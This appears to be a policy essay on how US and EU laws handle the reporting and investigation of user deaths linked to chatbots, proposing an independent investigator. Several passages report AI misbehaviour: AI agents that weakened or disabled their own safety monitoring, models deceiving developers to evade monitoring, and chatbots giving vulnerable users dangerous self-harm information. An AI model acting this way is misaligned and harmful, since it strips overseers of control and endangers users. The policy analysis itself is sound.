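### What counts as a "critical safety incident"

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, there are four kinds:

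1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

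A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

One suicide is far below this threshold. Even 51 suicides would not count, because they would be separate incidents. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not count either, whatever its death toll, because a person carried it out with guns. The death of the woman who reduced her epilepsy medication on ChatGPT's advice also falls outside the definition.

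The third kind of incident comes closest, since one death is enough and the law does not define "loss of control". A family's lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that breaks the developer's own rules on self-harm. But the legislature's findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, so a court would probably read the phrase more narrowly.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so the developer of a companion app that runs on a smaller model would not have to report any harm to its users under it, even a death.

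New York copied these definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it closely follows the other two. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer is following its plan for catastrophic risks, so individual deaths would probably not come up.

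All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. A user planning a shooting does not in itself count as such an incident, so OpenAI would not have had to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's account under any of these laws.

Employees may have little protection if they speak up about such a case. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, defines "covered employees" as those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. That may not include someone who reviews flagged conversations about suicide or guns.

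Other developers would learn little from the reports even if the laws covered individual deaths. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later.

There are good reasons for a narrow definition. California's legislature wanted early warning of disasters without burdening small companies, and an emergency services office has no particular expertise in suicide. But a state could add a separate category for individual deaths and send those reports to its health department. New York's officials could propose this in their yearly report, which must include any recommended changes to the law. California has asked its technology department to review the definitions of covered models and companies every year, but not the definition of an incident.

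### California's companion chatbot law

California passed SB 243 in 2025 to regulate chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That description fits Character.AI and arguably ChatGPT, since the law exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else.

Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on three things:

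- how many times it showed users a crisis referral in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users

The report must contain only these items and no personal information, so a company could not use it to disclose a death. The office will publish the data.

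The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Adam Raine's conversations could have added dozens of referrals to the total, and nothing in the report would have shown that he died. The number could rise because more users are in distress, the software detects distress better, or the product has become more popular. The figures would be much more useful if the report also included the number of users and the number of deaths the company knows about.

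The law lets people injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That may encourage companies to maintain their protocols, but it leaves bereaved families to do the investigating.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to certain other harms. Article 73 of the Act requires a developer to report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the incident. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. For a chatbot, this duty to tell the authorities first could be the most valuable part, because the developer might otherwise replace the model before anyone had tested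 it.

However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use, such as recruitment, education or policing. The listed uses don't cover ordinary chatbots, but they do include emotion recognition, so a companion designed to infer a user's mood from their voice might qualify. The developer of a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device would mostly report deaths under the separate rules for medical devices.

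The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change in the package. Article 73 was not postponed, but it has little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

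The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) might let a developer avoid reporting a suicide even if its chatbot were high-risk. The draft's but-for test is met if the harm probably would not have happened without the incident, but a contributory cause like the one Molly Russell's coroner found might not meet it. The draft also excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use". OpenAI has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT, and could make the same argument here. But the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and developers have known for years that users invent harmless-sounding excuses.

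Under a different part of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the models behind ChatGPT, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records.

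A voluntary code of practice sets out what developers should report and when. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories must send: the chain of events, the model's involvement, an analysis of the root cause and the corrective action. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. Coroners rarely receive information this quickly or in this much detail. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined to. Developers that have not signed must still report serious incidents, but can show that they comply in another way.

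So a developer should probably report a European user's suicide if the log shows the chatbot giving dangerous information. But the developer judges its own involvement, so a company that sincerely believes its product did not cause a death can conclude that there was no serious incident. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA whether or not the automation was at fault, and a similar rule would work better for chatbots. The developer would report that a user had died and had discussed suicide with the chatbot, and somebody else would judge the chatbot's role in the death.

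### How a developer would find out

When a user dies, the developer usually sees only that the account is no longer being used, and none of the American laws requires it to find out why. Unless someone such as a coroner tells it about the death, it has nothing to act on. California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which would make it harder to ignore a coroner's letter.

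Developers have so far learned of deaths mainly from lawsuits, journalists and the police. They could learn of more in several ways.

**Checking public sources.** Signatories to the European code must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases. This takes little effort and would already identify some deaths. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry on Luca Cella Walker that names ChatGPT. Drug companies in the United States have a similar duty to report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them from any source. But public sources don't include deaths that families keep private.

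The code also requires a clear channel for reports from users and third parties. New York will require large developers to name three contacts for official questions about its law. If developers had to accept reports of deaths through the same contacts, a coroner in another country would know whom to write to. A bereaved parent should be able to use the channel without first proving a legal claim.

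A coroner or other official who finds a chatbot conversation on a dead person's phone could routinely notify the developer or a regulator. This would probably find the most cases for the least effort, but only if investigators look for chatbot use.

A developer could message users who have written about suicide and then stop using the product. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 1.8 million people out of 1.2 billion users. If just 1% of them stopped writing for ordinary reasons, the company would have 18,000 quiet accounts to check every week. A friendly message might help some of them, but a lack of reply would not show that someone had died. Contacting relatives would reveal private conversations, so a developer should do that only if the user had agreed in advance.

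Matching chatbot users' accounts with official death records would be more suitable for research than for urgent reporting, because the records take months to appear and many people use chatbots without giving their full name.

Lawsuits could also trigger a report. American manufacturers of consumer products must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission if, within a two-year period, three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff. A similar rule for chatbots could have required Character.AI to tell a regulator about the suits it settled in January 2026, even though the terms were secret. But the third settlement would usually come years after the first death.

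### Regulators that can demand information

Regulators can sometimes demand information from developers instead of waiting for them to report. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots, including how they test for and monitor harm, particularly to children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders for a general study, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

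This lets the agency compare companies, which isn't possible in a lawsuit against a single developer. It could find that one company has people review high-risk conversations while another relies entirely on software. But these studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot developer would probably have replaced its models many times in that period.

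State attorneys general can also demand documents. In June 2026, several of them jointly sent OpenAI a subpoena about its users' safety as the company prepared to go public. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect its customers. A company preparing to go public has an extra reason to cooperate, because it must tell investors about serious legal risks.

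Subpoenas work well for obtaining internal records, such as records of how many flagged conversations nobody read. But attorneys general look for violations of the law, and they usually keep what they collect confidential unless they sue or settle. Other developers may therefore never hear about a fault that was dangerous but legal.

The EU's AI Office gained stronger powers in July 2026 over chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The office can question staff, inspect premises in the EU, demand access to the system and order a company to keep data. It can also act on a complaint, so a bereaved family could ask it to look into a case.

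The office can also make a company's promises legally binding, fine the company for breaking them, and reopen the case. Coroners' reports most obviously lack this kind of enforcement. But the office may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which places few duties on a company that offers an ordinary chatbot. The most relevant duty is probably the ban on AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability. The office also may not use the information it collects for any other purpose, so it probably could not give a coroner the chat log. Ofcom can obtain data for a coroner, but only about children and not from every chatbot.

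### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers have shown that they can publish useful accounts of their own failures. Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) misbehaving. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. This is a good precedent for reporting deaths, because it shows that a company can describe what happened before it is sure of the cause.

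No developer appears to have published a similar review of a user's death. OpenAI has published general accounts of its work on mental health and its approach to lawsuits, but these do not explain step by step which safeguards failed in a particular case and what the company changed.

There are some good reasons for the difference. A developer can describe a misbehaving agent without revealing anyone's private life, but a review of a suicide could distress the family and identify the person who died. A death is also much more likely to lead to a lawsuit in which the family's lawyers quote the review. A developer could address the concerns about privacy and distress by asking the family's permission or by describing the fault without describing the person, but it cannot deal with the legal risk on its own.

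Voluntary publication also lets the company choose which incidents to publish. Without the full list, a reader of 19 published incidents cannot tell whether there were 20 or 2,000, or whether the company left out the most embarrassing ones.

Developers also share some information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Members could also use it to warn each other that a particular excuse gets past suicide safeguards, without having to say who had died.

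### Proposals for an investigator and a shared reporting system

The idea of an NTSB for software predates ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Faulty, Biased, or Malicious Algorithms Requires Independent Oversight* (2016), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that algorithms need review before release, monitoring during use, and independent investigation after serious failures. He later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board.

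More recent proposals have mostly been about reporting:

- Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The public's reports would matter most for suicides, because families often know about a death before the developer does.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended in *AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the UK government develop its own capacity to monitor and investigate incidents.
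- Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who find them in good faith, and a coordinating centre that passes each report to every developer that may have the same flaw. Nobody needs to have died first.
- Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what developers should keep for investigators, including activity logs, system documentation and access to the system itself.

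None of these was designed mainly for suicides, so someone would have to adapt them.

The rule for which deaths must be reported matters most. About 2,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the product had no effect, so no agency could fully investigate every user's death. It could instead require developers to send a short notification whenever they learned that a user had died after discussing suicide, violence or a medical treatment relevant to the death with the chatbot. Investigators would then choose a few cases to examine in depth, as the NTSB does with road crashes. They should choose some at random, because otherwise they would see only the cases that lawyers and journalists had found most shocking.

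The investigator would need legal power to obtain logs, internal messages and the old model, and to question staff under oath. It could publish recommendations and grade developers' replies, while a regulator kept the power to order changes. An American body would be best placed to do this because the largest developers are in the United States, but Congress would need to give it a clear exception to the Stored Communications Act. A British body could face the same problem Leo Barber's coroner had with Google.

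The Illinois audit rules offer a way to protect trade secrets. In the Senate's version of the bill, auditors can see unredacted documents, but the company may require them to read the documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company then publishes a redacted report. An investigator could accept similar conditions for a model's technical details, but it should make the redactions itself, because a company could keep an embarrassing decision out of the report by calling it a trade secret.

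### Objections

One objection is the cost of a new agency with specialists in both AI and suicide. New York has a partial answer, since it will charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act. These companies are few but rich, so a similar levy could pay for a small team. It would be harder to find engineers who understand the products but do not own shares in a developer or hope to work for one.

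A new investigator could also duplicate the work of coroners, police and courts. Families might have to give the same painful evidence several times, and a witness might say one thing to an investigator and another in court. The investigator could reduce this duplication by collecting the log once and sharing it with others who have a legal right to it, and by letting the police investigate first when they suspect a crime. Its job would also differ from a court's, because it could check whether other chatbots have the same fault rather than decide whether one company owes one family money.

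The most serious objection is that reporting could make companies less honest. If a report could cost a developer millions in court, its lawyers would write the report and tell engineers to put less in writing. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and American drug companies have a similar assurance. But a family's lawyer could still use the facts in a report, so these assurances may not comfort a cautious company much.

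In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others report mistakes, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI would suit near misses, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous information to a user who survives, but it would be wrong to let a company escape responsibility for a death by reporting it promptly.

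A compromise used by American hospitals would suit deaths involving chatbots better. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send their analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot make them disclose that analysis. The patient's medical records have no such protection. A similar law for chatbots could protect a developer's candid analysis of what went wrong while leaving the log, the safety flags and the reviewers' original notes available to the family. The developer could then be open with investigators without depriving the family of evidence.

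A board without the power to punish anyone may still be able to influence a large technology company. The US government briefly had such a board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it published a severely critical report on how hackers had used weaknesses at Microsoft to read American officials' email. The board could not compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated, accepted responsibility and said it would follow the recommendations. However, the federal government was also one of Microsoft's biggest customers, so the company had more reason to listen than a chatbot developer might.

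The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major hacking campaign. Congress had never written the board into law, so the administration could end its work without a vote. An AI investigator would need its own statute and secure funding, particularly if it was going to criticise companies with political influence.
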